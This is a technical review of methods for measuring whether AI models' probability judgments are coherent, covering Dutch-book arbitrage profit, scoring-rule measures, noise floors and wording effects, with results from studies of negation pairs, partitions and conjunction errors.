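To combine violations across many items, a tester can average the gaps with or without their signs. The unsigned average shows how large the violations are, and the signed average shows whether they tend to go in one direction. If two negation pairs add up to 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1, the unsigned average is 0.2 but the signed average is 0. Li and colleagues also count how often both answers in a negation pair fall on the same side of 0.5. For such a pair, software that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 would accept both the statement and its negation, or reject both.

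The averages can also show which kind of question causes the incoherence. Exactly one label applies to each item, so coherent answers to the three single-label questions average 1/3, whichever label is correct, and coherent answers to the other six yes/no questions average 2/3. If a model's negation pairs add up to 1.07 on average, with single-label answers averaging 0.40 and negated ones 0.67, the excess comes from the single-label questions rather than from the word "not".

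Multiple-choice probabilities always add up to 1, but yes/no probabilities may not, so Li and colleagues compare the two formats twice, first with the raw yes/no probabilities and then after dividing them by their sum. A difference that remains after the division cannot be due to an inflated total.

### The complete test

Andrews and Sarkar take all the answers at once and find the best possible Dutch book against them. This can catch a contradiction that a list of separate checks would miss because nobody thought to look for it.

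The first step is to list the atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the events distinguish between them. The central bank forecast, including the 0.8 for "the bank will change its rate", has four events but only three atoms: no change, cut and rise. The second step is to write the incidence matrix M, which has a row for each event and a column for each atom. An entry is 1 if the event occurs when that atom does, and 0 if not:

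| Event | Stated probability | No change | Cut | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bettor now chooses a stake bᵢ for each event. Here a positive stake means buying the bet and a negative one means selling it, the reverse of the sign in the earlier proof. If atom j occurs, the profit is

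b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

The arbitrage profit is the highest value of this sum that the bettor can guarantee, whichever atom occurs, using stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1. Without that limit, the bettor could double any sure profit by doubling every stake.

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The computer maximizes v, subject to the stake limit and, for each atom, a constraint that the bets earn at least v if that atom occurs. In the example, the largest guaranteed profit is 0.15. The bettor sells half a unit of "no change" for 0.25 and half a unit of "change" for 0.40, then pays out 0.5 whatever the bank does. Selling a third of a unit on each of the three outcomes, as in the simple test of the partition sum, would earn only 0.067.

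In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to either. With these probabilities as prices, buying a third of a unit of the bet on each of the first two and selling a third of a unit of the bet on the last earns 0.0111 whatever the return is.

### Profit as distance

The arbitrage profit can also be interpreted without betting, as the distance from the original probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. In the example, lowering "no change" from 0.5 to 0.35 and "change" from 0.8 to 0.65 makes the two add up to 1. A cut and a rise can then have probabilities of 0.375 and 0.275. The largest change is 0.15, and every other coherent set requires a change at least that large.

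To see why, take any probability distribution π over the atoms, and let πᵢ be the probability that it implies for event i. If π is correct, the bettor's average profit is

b₁(π₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(πₙ − pₙ).

The bettor's guaranteed profit is the lowest average profit that any π can produce, because an average is never below its lowest entry and π can put all its weight on the bettor's worst atom. The problem can be treated as a game in which the bettor chooses the stakes to raise this average and an opponent chooses π to lower it. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor does best by staking everything on the event with the largest gap between πᵢ and pᵢ, which gives an average profit equal to that gap. The opponent therefore picks the π whose largest gap is smallest.

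Dragonevskiy credits this equivalence, which mathematicians call a duality, to work on incoherence by Schervish and colleagues (2002) and by De Bona and Finger (2015). It implies that the profit is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. Andrews stresses that this is useful in practice because, if a model passes, no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent.

For a partition of n outcomes, the duality gives a simple formula. If the total is T, the corrections must add up to the gap between T and 1, so at least one of them must be |T − 1|/n or more. Spreading the gap equally achieves this minimum, so

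arbitrage profit = |T − 1|/n.

For a negation pair, the profit is half the gap.

The formula fails when T is above 1 and some answers are too close to zero to fall by their full share. In the earlier forecast of (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), the last answer can fall only by 0.1, so the other two must fall by 0.2 each, and the profit is 0.2 instead of 0.167. The bettor earns this by ignoring the third outcome and selling half a unit on each of the other two for 0.7 in total, then paying out at most 0.5.

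Dividing by n makes profits hard to compare across partitions of different sizes, because a badly inflated total can yield a small arbitrage profit when there are many outcomes. A total of 1.2 gives a profit of 0.1 for two outcomes, 0.067 for three and only 0.02 for ten, provided none of the ten answers is below 0.02.

### Guaranteed improvement in score

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor's profit in another way. They imagine a market maker who adjusts the price after every trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. This is exactly the improvement in the log score from replacing the forecast p with p′. Their measure is the largest total improvement that some new set of forecasts can guarantee, whatever happens. For a negation pair it is

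−2 ln(√(s(1 − n)) + √((1 − s)n)),

where s is the probability of the statement and n that of its negation. If s + n = 1, the square roots add up to 1 and the measure is zero.

The same idea works with other scoring rules. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines the distance from a coherent forecast to the model's forecast as the expected extra penalty for giving the model's forecast when the coherent one is correct. As in the earlier proofs, moving to the nearest coherent forecast improves the score by at least this distance, whatever the outcome. No replacement can guarantee more, because if the nearest coherent forecast were correct, no replacement would improve the score by more than this distance on average. The largest guaranteed improvement therefore equals the model's distance from coherence. Under the Brier score, this is the squared distance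 used in the earlier geometric proof.

The measures can rank the same answers differently:

| Statement, negation | Gap from 1 | Arbitrage profit | Brier improvement | Log improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.057 |
| 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.288 |

Under arbitrage profit and the Brier score, the second and third pairs are equally bad, which Paleka and colleagues find counterintuitive. In the third pair, the answer of 0.89 implies that the negation has a probability of 0.11, eleven times the 0.01 that the model gave it. Under the log measure, this pair is more than five times as bad as the second. The better ranking depends on how people use the answers. An insurer pricing a rare disaster should care a great deal about a factor of eleven. But the second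 pair is worse for a program that acts whenever a statement's probability exceeds 0.45, because that pair's answers imply 0.5 and 0.4 for the statement, on opposite sides of the threshold. The third pair's answers imply 0.89 and 0.99, both above it.

Both score measures also grow roughly with the square of the gap, so they give more weight than arbitrage profit does to rare but large contradictions. Suppose one model always gives 0.525 to both a statement and its negation. Another model's pairs add up to exactly 1 nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it gives 0.75 to both. The average arbitrage profit is 0.025 for each model, but the average log improvements are 0.0025 and 0.029, so the second model is more than ten times worse by that measure. If a model gives probability 1 to both a statement and its negation, the arbitrage profit is 0.5 but the log improvement is infinite, so a single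 such pair makes the average log improvement infinite too.

Arbitrage profit depends on the worst contradiction, not the number of contradictions. When two unrelated partitions are tested together, the profit is the larger of the two separate profits. Paleka and colleagues add up the improvements from their checks, so a second contradiction raises the total. They count a check as failed at an improvement of 0.01, which is about what a model gets by assigning 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation.

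Some of Paleka and colleagues' checks involve conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability that both occur. If A doesn't happen, the question about B given A has no answer, and they give it a score of zero.

### Too many statements to check

The linear program has a constraint for every atom. This is manageable for a partition, where each outcome is an atom, but the number of atoms grows quickly when events can combine freely. Andrews and Sarkar divide a stock's daily return into four ranges, so a one-day forecast has 4 atoms and a four-day forecast has 4⁴ = 256. Twenty logically independent yes/no statements have over a million atoms, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

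A clever program can avoid listing every atom in some cases, but probably not in all. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to each of many complicated statements. Its answers are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Checking this is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and no known method for such problems stays fast as they grow. Dragonevskiy cites results from 1988 and 1991 that checking coherence in general is also NP-complete.

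The usual compromise is to test small groups of related statements. If the group size is fixed, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of statements, and each group needs only a small program. Most of Paleka and colleagues' checks use three or four questions, and the rest use two. The profit from a small group is a lower bound on the profit from the full set, because a bettor facing the full set could make the same bets and ignore everything else.

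Finding no incoherence is much weaker evidence than finding it, because a test that omits even one outcome in a partition can miss the incoherence. Suppose a model gives 0.11 to each outcome in a partition of ten. Any nine of its answers add up to 0.99, which is coherent because the tenth outcome could have the remaining 0.01. Only a test of all ten shows that the total is 1.1.

Even the complete test covers only the probabilities that a model gives at one time. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) study a separate requirement, that a model's current probabilities match the average of its possible later ones, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a model gives a rate cut a probability of 0.4 today and gives high and low inflation figures equal probability. If it would give the cut 0.2 after a high figure and 0.4 after a low one, the average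 is 0.3. Its forecasts fail this requirement, although they could be coherent on each day.

### Rounding and repeated answers

A coherent model can seem incoherent because it rounds its answers. By the duality, the arbitrage profit from rounding cannot exceed the largest amount by which rounding changes any answer. With the four decimal places that Andrews and Sarkar ask for, this profit is at most 0.00005. With two decimal places, it is at most 0.005, and three rounded answers can put the partition sum off by as much as 0.015. Li and colleagues compare Jev, which returns two decimals, with an ordinary language model, so they round the ordinary model's answers to two decimals as well.

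Answers can also vary between identical requests. To estimate the resulting noise floor, Li and colleagues ask every question twice. If the answers for a negation pair are s and n the first time and s′ and n′ the second time, the noise floor is the average over all pairs of

|(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2.

Subtracting one run from the other removes any stable incoherence and leaves only noise. The difference contains noise from both runs, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single run, and it is divided by √2 to correct for this. For example, if the answers are 0.62 and 0.44 on the first run and 0.60 and 0.45 on the second, they sum to 1.06 and 1.05. The gap from 1 is 0.06 on the first run, but this pair of runs adds only 0.01/√2 ≈ 0.007 to the noise floor. The correction is exact if the noise is independent and normally distributed, and approximate for answers with two decimals.

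A partition sum needs its own noise floor because it adds more answers than a negation pair does. If the noise is independent and equally large for every answer, the floor for three outcomes is √1.5, or about 1.22, times the floor for a negation pair.

Averaging the answers from several runs before testing is another remedy. The arbitrage profit from averaged answers is never higher than the average profit from the separate runs, and any drop shows how much of the apparent incoherence was noise.

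Paleka and colleagues have a second measure that assumes a level of noise instead of estimating it. They imagine a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster's answers would vary a little by chance, more so near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. For a negation pair, the measure is

|s + n − 1| / √(s(1 − s) + n(1 − n) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. The pair 0.5 and 0.59 just passes. The 400 simulations are a choice about how strict to be, so this test does not show how noisy a particular model is.

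### Separating wording from incoherence

Repeating a question word for word does not show how much the answer depends on the wording. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates the effect of wording from incoherence that persists across wordings. His test uses the law of total probability. In one item, a model reads reports about whether a factory will close, including one from a newspaper that may be careful or careless. Separate questions ask for the probability that the factory will close, the probability that the newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers satisfy

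0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374,

where 0.258 is the probability that the newspaper is careful.

For each item, Potash calculates a residual r, the difference between the model's direct answer and the figure that its other answers imply. He measures it in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which a step from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 33% to 50%. He then asks some of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that…", "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". If r̄ is an item's average residual over the three wordings, then

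σ² = the average over items of the variance of r across wordings,

persistent² = the average over items of r̄², minus σ²/3.

The first formula measures wording noise. The second removes the noise that remains in an average of three wordings. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero. The square root of the result is the persistent residual.

Suppose one item has residuals of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and another has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The averages are 0 and 0.4, and the sample variances are 0.07 and 0.01. Then σ² is 0.04, the persistent part is 0.08 − 0.04/3 = 0.067, and its square root is about 0.26. All of the persistent part comes from the second item, since the first item's residuals sum to zero. The same formulas work for a partition if r is the gap between the partition sum and 1.

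Two of Potash's models had the same average residual, 0.26, but their persistent residuals were 0.11 and 0.28, though with wide margins of error. Averaging over wordings should therefore help the first model much more than the second. Potash also splits the persistent residual into a lean that all items share and a spread that differs between items. A fixed correction could remove only the lean.

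Testing three similar wordings cannot rule out every effect of language, and Li and colleagues concede that their study does not control for this. In their data, "not X" and "either of the other two" mean the same thing, yet Jev's answers to them differed by an average of 0.060, almost as much as the average gap of 0.064 on negation pairs. Some of the negation gap may therefore come from general sensitivity to wording. Such inconsistency is still a defect in a forecaster, because a bettor can buy under one description and sell under the other, but it does not show that the model has trouble with negation.

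### Confidence, negation and faulty readouts

A model whose answers are all near 0 or 1 may look more coherent than one that gives cautious answers, because its small contradictions change the probabilities very little. If it gives 0.99 to a statement and 0.02 to its negation, the gap between their sum and 1 is only 0.01. One remedy is to compare two models only on statements to which they give similar probabilities. Li and colleagues used statements where the two models' probabilities were within 0.10 of each other. Another remedy is to use log-odds, which add up to 0 for a statement and its negation when the answers are coherent. The pairs (0.97, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.52) both have a gap of 0.02, but their log-odds add up to −1.12 and 0.08 respectively.

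Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so testers have to limit answers to a range, usually 0.01 to 0.99. Li and colleagues treat their log-odds results as secondary because the results depend on the limits chosen. Potash uses the same limits. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers lie at or beyond them, but he reports that his conclusions do not depend on the choice of limits. He also keeps only items in which the correct probabilities of both the main event (such as the factory closing) and the unknown behind it (such as whether the newspaper is careful) lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because answers near 0 or 1 would be coherent almost automatically.

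Dragonevskiy reports confidence alongside incoherence. Confidence ranges from 0, for an answer of 0.5, to 1, for complete certainty. He also warns against pooling different kinds of checks, because a model that is always certain can easily pass many checks on paraphrases or on "A and B", and these passes can hide large violations on negation pairs.

Two of Li and colleagues' labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already express falsity, so a model might misread the double negative "not contradiction". They therefore repeat their comparison without these labels. They also ask "Is it true that the label is not X?" because "Is the label not X?" can seem to suggest that the answer is yes. The question about "either of the other two" describes the same event as "not X" without a negation.

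A faulty readout can produce incoherence that does not come from the model's judgment. In one of Dragonevskiy's tests, a Cyrillic letter that marked an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. The error passed his check that at least half the probability went to permitted answers, and he found it by comparing the model's answers to the same question in different formats. Li and colleagues test the ordinary language model with two readouts to see whether their comparison with Jev holds under both.

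### Choosing the events

A measure of incoherence also depends on which questions the tester asks. Adding an event can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new event. In the central bank example, the profit is 0.067 for the three outcomes alone and 0.15 after adding "the bank will change its rate". The profit rose because the extra question exposed a larger contradiction, not because the model became less coherent. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same events.

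Comparing different kinds of questions is harder, since a set of closely related events may also contain more events. Andrews and Sarkar therefore use eight events in both versions of their two-stock test, so that any difference in profit comes from how closely the events are related. Four of the events are the ranges for the first stock's return, and the other four each combine a range for the first stock with a range for the second. In one version, the four combinations together make up a single range for the first stock, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range. In the other version, each combination belongs to a different range and only has to be no more probable than that range.

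## What tests on competing answers have found

When a model judges competing answers to one question separately, its probabilities rarely add up to 1. The totals vary widely, with some readouts giving totals well above 1 and others well below. The most detailed evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who put their ten questions about each item to TypeSafe's Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model from Alibaba.

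### Three labels, two models

Of the 160 items, 100 are the sentence pairs with the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". In the other 60, the model reads a medical research question and passages from a study, but not the study's conclusion. It judges whether the passages support yes ("affirmative"), no ("negative") or neither ("inconclusive"). Each item has three labels, which gives 480 negation pairs.

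Li and colleagues took Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the first token of its answer and from numbers it wrote out. They switched off its reasoning mode.

| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between a negation pair's total and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total of a negation pair | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
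| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average partition sum | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's first-token readout rejected both a statement and its negation. It did worst on "entailment", where the claim that the label applied got an average probability of 0.11 and its negation got only 0.42.

The probabilities that Qwen wrote out were off less often than Jev's, but by a larger amount when they were. This is partly because 70% of Qwen's answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. A pair with one of each adds up to 1, which is coherent, but a pair with 0.95 twice adds up to 1.9.

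Qwen's two readouts also erred in opposite directions on the same questions. For each negation pair, the first-token probabilities summed to an average of 0.26 less than 1, while the verbalized probabilities summed to 0.05 more than 1. The verbalized readout's average partition sum of 1.03 makes it look more coherent than it was, because that average combines totals of about 0.91 on the sentence pairs and 1.22 on the medical questions.

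Random variation explains little of this. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its average gap, and the floor for Qwen's first-token readout was 0.006. Jev's higher confidence doesn't fully explain its greater coherence either. On the 253 pairs where the two models gave similar probabilities to the label, the average gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's first-token readout. Leaving out "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives, made the difference larger, with average gaps of 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for Qwen.

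Jev was most incoherent when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7. Its average gap was 0.142 in that range, but 0.018 when the probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The gap for Qwen's first-token readout was nearly the same in both ranges, at 0.296 and 0.272. In many pairs, the readout gave a probability near 0 to the label but also a low probability to the statement that the label did not apply. This suggests that its gaps come from how it handles such negative statements rather than from uncertainty about the label.

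The comparison covers only one language model, with reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show that typed-decision models are more coherent than language models in general.

### How one bias causes several violations

In an analysis that they added after the main one, Li and colleagues measured how far each model's average answers were from the 1/3 or 2/3 that coherence requires:

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
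|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | +0.047 | −0.095 | +0.009 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | +0.007 | −0.169 | +0.046 |
| The label is either of the other two | 0.667 | −0.043 | −0.232 | not asked |

Jev's excess of 0.047 on single labels accounts for most of its systematic error. A negation pair contains one answer about a single label and one negated answer, so its total is too high by 0.047 + 0.007 = 0.054 on average. A partition sum contains three answers about single labels, so it is too high by 3 × 0.047 = 0.141 on average. The partition's error is much larger than the negation pairs' only because it includes the same bias three times. The bias is very regular, since Jev's partition sum was above 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

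Two biases can also cancel out in an average. When Li and colleagues paired "the label is X" with "the label is either of the other two", Jev's totals were too high by only 0.004 on average, because its excess on the first question (0.047) nearly cancelled its shortfall on the second (0.043). Individual pairs were still off by an average of 0.054. When they instead compared "either of the other two" with the sum of its two parts, the errors added up, and the combined statement fell short by 0.043 + 2 × 0.047 = 0.137.

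The word "not" is therefore not Jev's main problem, but it may be the main problem for Qwen's written probabilities. Those were too high for negation pairs by about as much as Jev's, and nearly all of the excess came from the negated questions. Qwen's first-token readout gave too little probability to every kind of statement, and least of all to "either of the other two", which doesn't contain the word "not". For almost 30% of the "either of the other two" questions, "yes" and "no" together had less than 0.8 of the next-token probability, which makes the readout less reliable. Without these cases, the average gap for this kind of pair fell from 0.343 to 0.278, still far above Jev's.

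An inflated total only partly explains why yes/no and multiple-choice answers disagree. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by an average of 0.091 between the two formats, and dividing its three yes/no probabilities by their sum raised the difference to 0.096. For Qwen's first-token readout, the same step reduced the difference from 0.131 to 0.085.

### Other audits of Jev

Li and colleagues summarize several smaller audits that programmers published within days of Jev's release. The largest, Jevify, used 4,749 groups of related questions and found a sure loss of 0.081 for Jev, against 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models not tuned for the task. Another found that Jev's probabilities for complementary statements added up to between 0.71 and 1.42, and that yes/no answers differed by 0.125 on average from answers to two-option multiple-choice questions.

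Other tasks produced smaller errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses Jev to judge other models' answers. On 48 such examples, the probabilities in negation pairs summed to a total that differed from 1 by 0.045, and the two question formats gave probabilities that differed by 0.055. When Jev sorted texts by topic, the error for negation pairs was only 0.016, no more than the change from rewording a question. Jev may be uncertain less often when sorting by topic, and Li and colleagues found most of its incoherence in uncertain cases. These figures come from different questions and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the tasks precisely. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) applies the same 50 tests to 21 openly released models of this type.

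Multiple-choice answers from Jev always add up to 1, but they can contradict each other when the list of options changes. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with 299,463 calls, mostly about customer requests. They first offered Jev two options, the correct label A and its strongest wrong rival B, and then added a third option C. If the answers come from one distribution restricted to the listed options, the new option lowers both probabilities by the same factor:

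P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C)) and P(B) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C)).

Adding an option must not change the ratio P(A)/P(B), but it changed Jev's. Even an unrelated option, such as a news topic among banking requests, typically shifted the log-odds between A and B by 0.20 to 0.23 after allowing for random variation, although the new option got at most 0.1% of the probability. With only two options, a shift of 0.2 would turn a probability of 0.60 into 0.65. With 255 options on the list, the typical shift was about 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

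If the added answer is a paraphrase of the wrong answer B, the two are the same event, so coherence requires only that the correct label keep its probability. Jev came close to meeting this requirement, as the correct label's average probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640. But Jev gave the paraphrase only about a third of the two wordings' combined probability.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each option almost eliminated the effect of the list but reduced accuracy. The option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's multiple-choice answer. A model may judge an answer better when the prompt includes the alternatives, in which case some dependence on the list would be useful. Even so, Rajput and colleagues make a good case that users should not compare probabilities from different lists as if each probability depended only on its option.

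Jev can also break the simpler rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either of them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this mistake famous in 1983 with a description of a woman called Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. Many people judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev which of two such statements was more probable. Jev was right in all 500 responses to a classic version of the problem but wrong in all 500 responses to an adapted version, where it gave the correct answer a probability of only 2% to 3%.

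Jev may have seen the classic version, or discussions of it, during training, though the test doesn't prove this. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 15,000 responses, of which 54% were wrong. Jev was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. In two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. A score on one well-known puzzle is therefore weak evidence of whether Jev follows the rule.

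### Fine labels and broad categories

Many practical systems sort a request in two steps, first into a broad category such as banking and then into a specific label such as "pay bill". Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested whether the two-step method gives the same probabilities as choosing among all the specific labels at once. He compared Jev with Laya, a small open typed-decision model, on 2,500 examples from three public collections, one of factual questions and two of requests to digital assistants.

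For each example, Joy asked for the broad category, for the specific label, and for the specific label on the assumption that each category in turn was correct. Coherent answers satisfy two requirements. The probability of a category equals the sum of the probabilities of its labels, and

P(pay bill) = P(banking) × P(pay bill, assuming banking).

Joy measured violations of the first requirement by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose a model gives banking 0.7 and travel 0.3 on the broad question, but its probabilities for the specific labels under each add up to 0.5. The total variation is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions agree.

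| Collection | Jev, total variation | Laya, total variation | Jev, accuracy in one step and two | Laya, accuracy in one step and two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6 categories, 50 labels) | 0.219 | 0.424 | 72.2%, 60.4% | 28.8%, 34.4% |
| CLINC150 (10 categories, 150 labels) | 0.349 | 0.587 | 91.0%, 68.1% | 23.1%, 44.4% |
| MASSIVE (18 categories, 60 labels) | 0.257 | 0.689 | 83.3%, 66.9% | 23.8%, 33.0% |

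Two-step accuracy is measured by multiplying the probabilities as in the formula and choosing the label with the highest result. This method was less accurate than the other method on all three collections for Jev, and more accurate on all three for Laya. Either method can therefore be the more accurate one for an incoherent model, and the amount of incoherence is not enough to tell which.

These gaps are too large to be noise alone. In a sample of 90 examples, repeating the same question about specific labels moved only 0.016 to 0.042 of Jev's probability, depending on the collection, and reordering the options moved 0.062 to 0.168.

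But some of the gap may not be incoherence, because the broad question did not list the specific labels in each category. One user asked for help to pay an electricity bill. Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.00 when it chose among specific labels, but gave banking 0 when it chose among broad categories, favoring "utility" instead. In the collection, "pay bill" belongs to banking. A person who did not know this could give the same two answers without contradicting themselves.

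This ambiguity matters a lot on CLINC150. When Joy had Jev commit to one category and then choose within it, 317 of its 354 errors came from the choice of category. Li and colleagues' smaller gaps are better evidence of incoherence, because their questions define every label and state that exactly one applies. Joy's larger gaps still matter to someone building a two-step system, since the wrong category leads to the wrong label whether or not the model contradicted itself.

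### Tests on statements and their negations

Incoherence was common in language models before typed-decision models appeared. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a set of 517 uncertain claims, for example that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims, along with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version of each, and the researchers checked them by hand. They tested six models on 400 of the claims and GPT-4o on 100.

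When the seven models were simply asked for a percentage, their probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a total more than 5 points away from 100% in an average of 86% of pairs, more than 10 points away in 72%, and more than 15 points away in 64%. GPT-4o did better than most, but its totals were off by more than 10 points in 59% of pairs. Each probability was the average of five answers, so random variation is unlikely to explain much of this.

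More elaborate methods barely helped. When Freedman and Toni told the models to think step by step, 73% of pairs missed by more than 10 points. When the models first generated arguments for and against each claim and rated their strength, the share was 71%. For the two OpenAI models, the researchers also averaged the numbers each model might have written, weighting each number by its next-token probability. With this method, 58% of GPT-4o's pairs missed by more than 10 points, almost the same as before.

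The models gave a narrower claim a lower probability than the original in only 58% of cases, and a broader claim a higher one in 72%. This test is stricter than coherence requires, because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. A model that rounds to the nearest 5 or 10 points will often give the same probability to two claims that differ only slightly. Their prompt also encouraged moderate answers when in doubt, which may have brought the probabilities closer together.

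Newer models that can reason still contradict themselves between conversations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B, which does not reason before it answers. They built 30 scenarios from questions about future events. Ten paired a question with its negation, ten asked about the same quantity at six successive thresholds, and ten asked the same question in two wordings. A scenario failed if a bettor could make any guaranteed profit from the answers.

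When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had a failure rate above 50%. Gemini gave a 50% chance to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to a candidate who is not a Democrat. It also gave a 60% chance to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but 80% to Russia controlling at least 75%, even though the second outcome is impossible without the first. When the questions were asked one after another in the same chat, Gemini failed 10% of the scenarios and Gemma failed only one of the 30.

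These failure rates do not measure the size of the contradictions, because Filbry and colleagues counted a one-percentage-point gap the same as a fifty-point gap. They also drew only one answer to each question, at a setting that allows random variation, and did not estimate how large that variation was, so chance alone may have caused some of the failures. Gemini's 20-point error about the Donbas is harder to attribute to chance than a total of 105% for the election.

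### Support theory and human judgment

People's probabilities are also incoherent, and in a more regular way than the word suggests. According to support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

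s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. For a statement and its negation, the two probabilities add up to 1 automatically. But a vague description such as "not A" brings fewer possibilities to mind than a list of them would, so it tends to have less support than its parts do together.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C each have a support of 1. If "not A" had all the support of B and C, its support would be 2, and A would get a probability of 1/3. If its support is only 1.6, A gets 1/2.6, or about 0.385. The same goes for B and C, so the partition sum is about 1.15. Spelling out "not A" as "B or C" might raise its support to 1.8 and its probability from 0.615 to 0.643. Psychologists call this increase the unpacking effect. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) gives an example from Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky, who found that people judged death by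 murder more probable when the question mentioned murder by a stranger or by an acquaintance.

Support theory therefore predicts that people's probabilities add up to about 1 for two alternatives and to more than 1 for three or more. The excess typically grows as the division becomes finer, according to *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013). Li and colleagues compared their two models with this pattern:

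| | Prediction for people | Jev | Qwen, first-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation | about 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Three labels | above 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| "Either of the other two" minus "not X" | above 0 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Jev resembles people in the first two rows, though its negation pairs are a little too high. Qwen's first-token readout does not resemble them in any row. Both models gave the explicit list a lower probability than the negation, so neither shows the unpacking effect. Support theory's explanation of human partition sums therefore does not apply to Jev, even though Jev's partition sum is close to the one in the example.

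### The sampling explanation

An alternative explanation is that estimates lean toward 0.5, which can happen even without vague descriptions. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts developed a version of it for people in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), in which random errors distort otherwise coherent judgments. They point out that if every estimate were too high, the two estimates in a negation pair would add up to more than 1, but they add up to about 1.

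Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied a related theory, the Bayesian Sampler, to language models. In this theory, a person imagines or remembers N cases and counts how often the event occurs. Because a small sample is unreliable, the person combines the count with a prior expectation that favors neither side, which works like adding β imaginary cases in which the event occurs and β in which it does not. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

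(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β) = (1 − 2d)θ + d, where d = β / (N + 2β).

For example, with N = 10 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.83 and 0.17, which add up to 1. But underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which add up to 1.08. The average total over n outcomes is 1 + (n − 2)d, so it is 1 for two outcomes and rises by d with each additional outcome.

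Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events about the weather and politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

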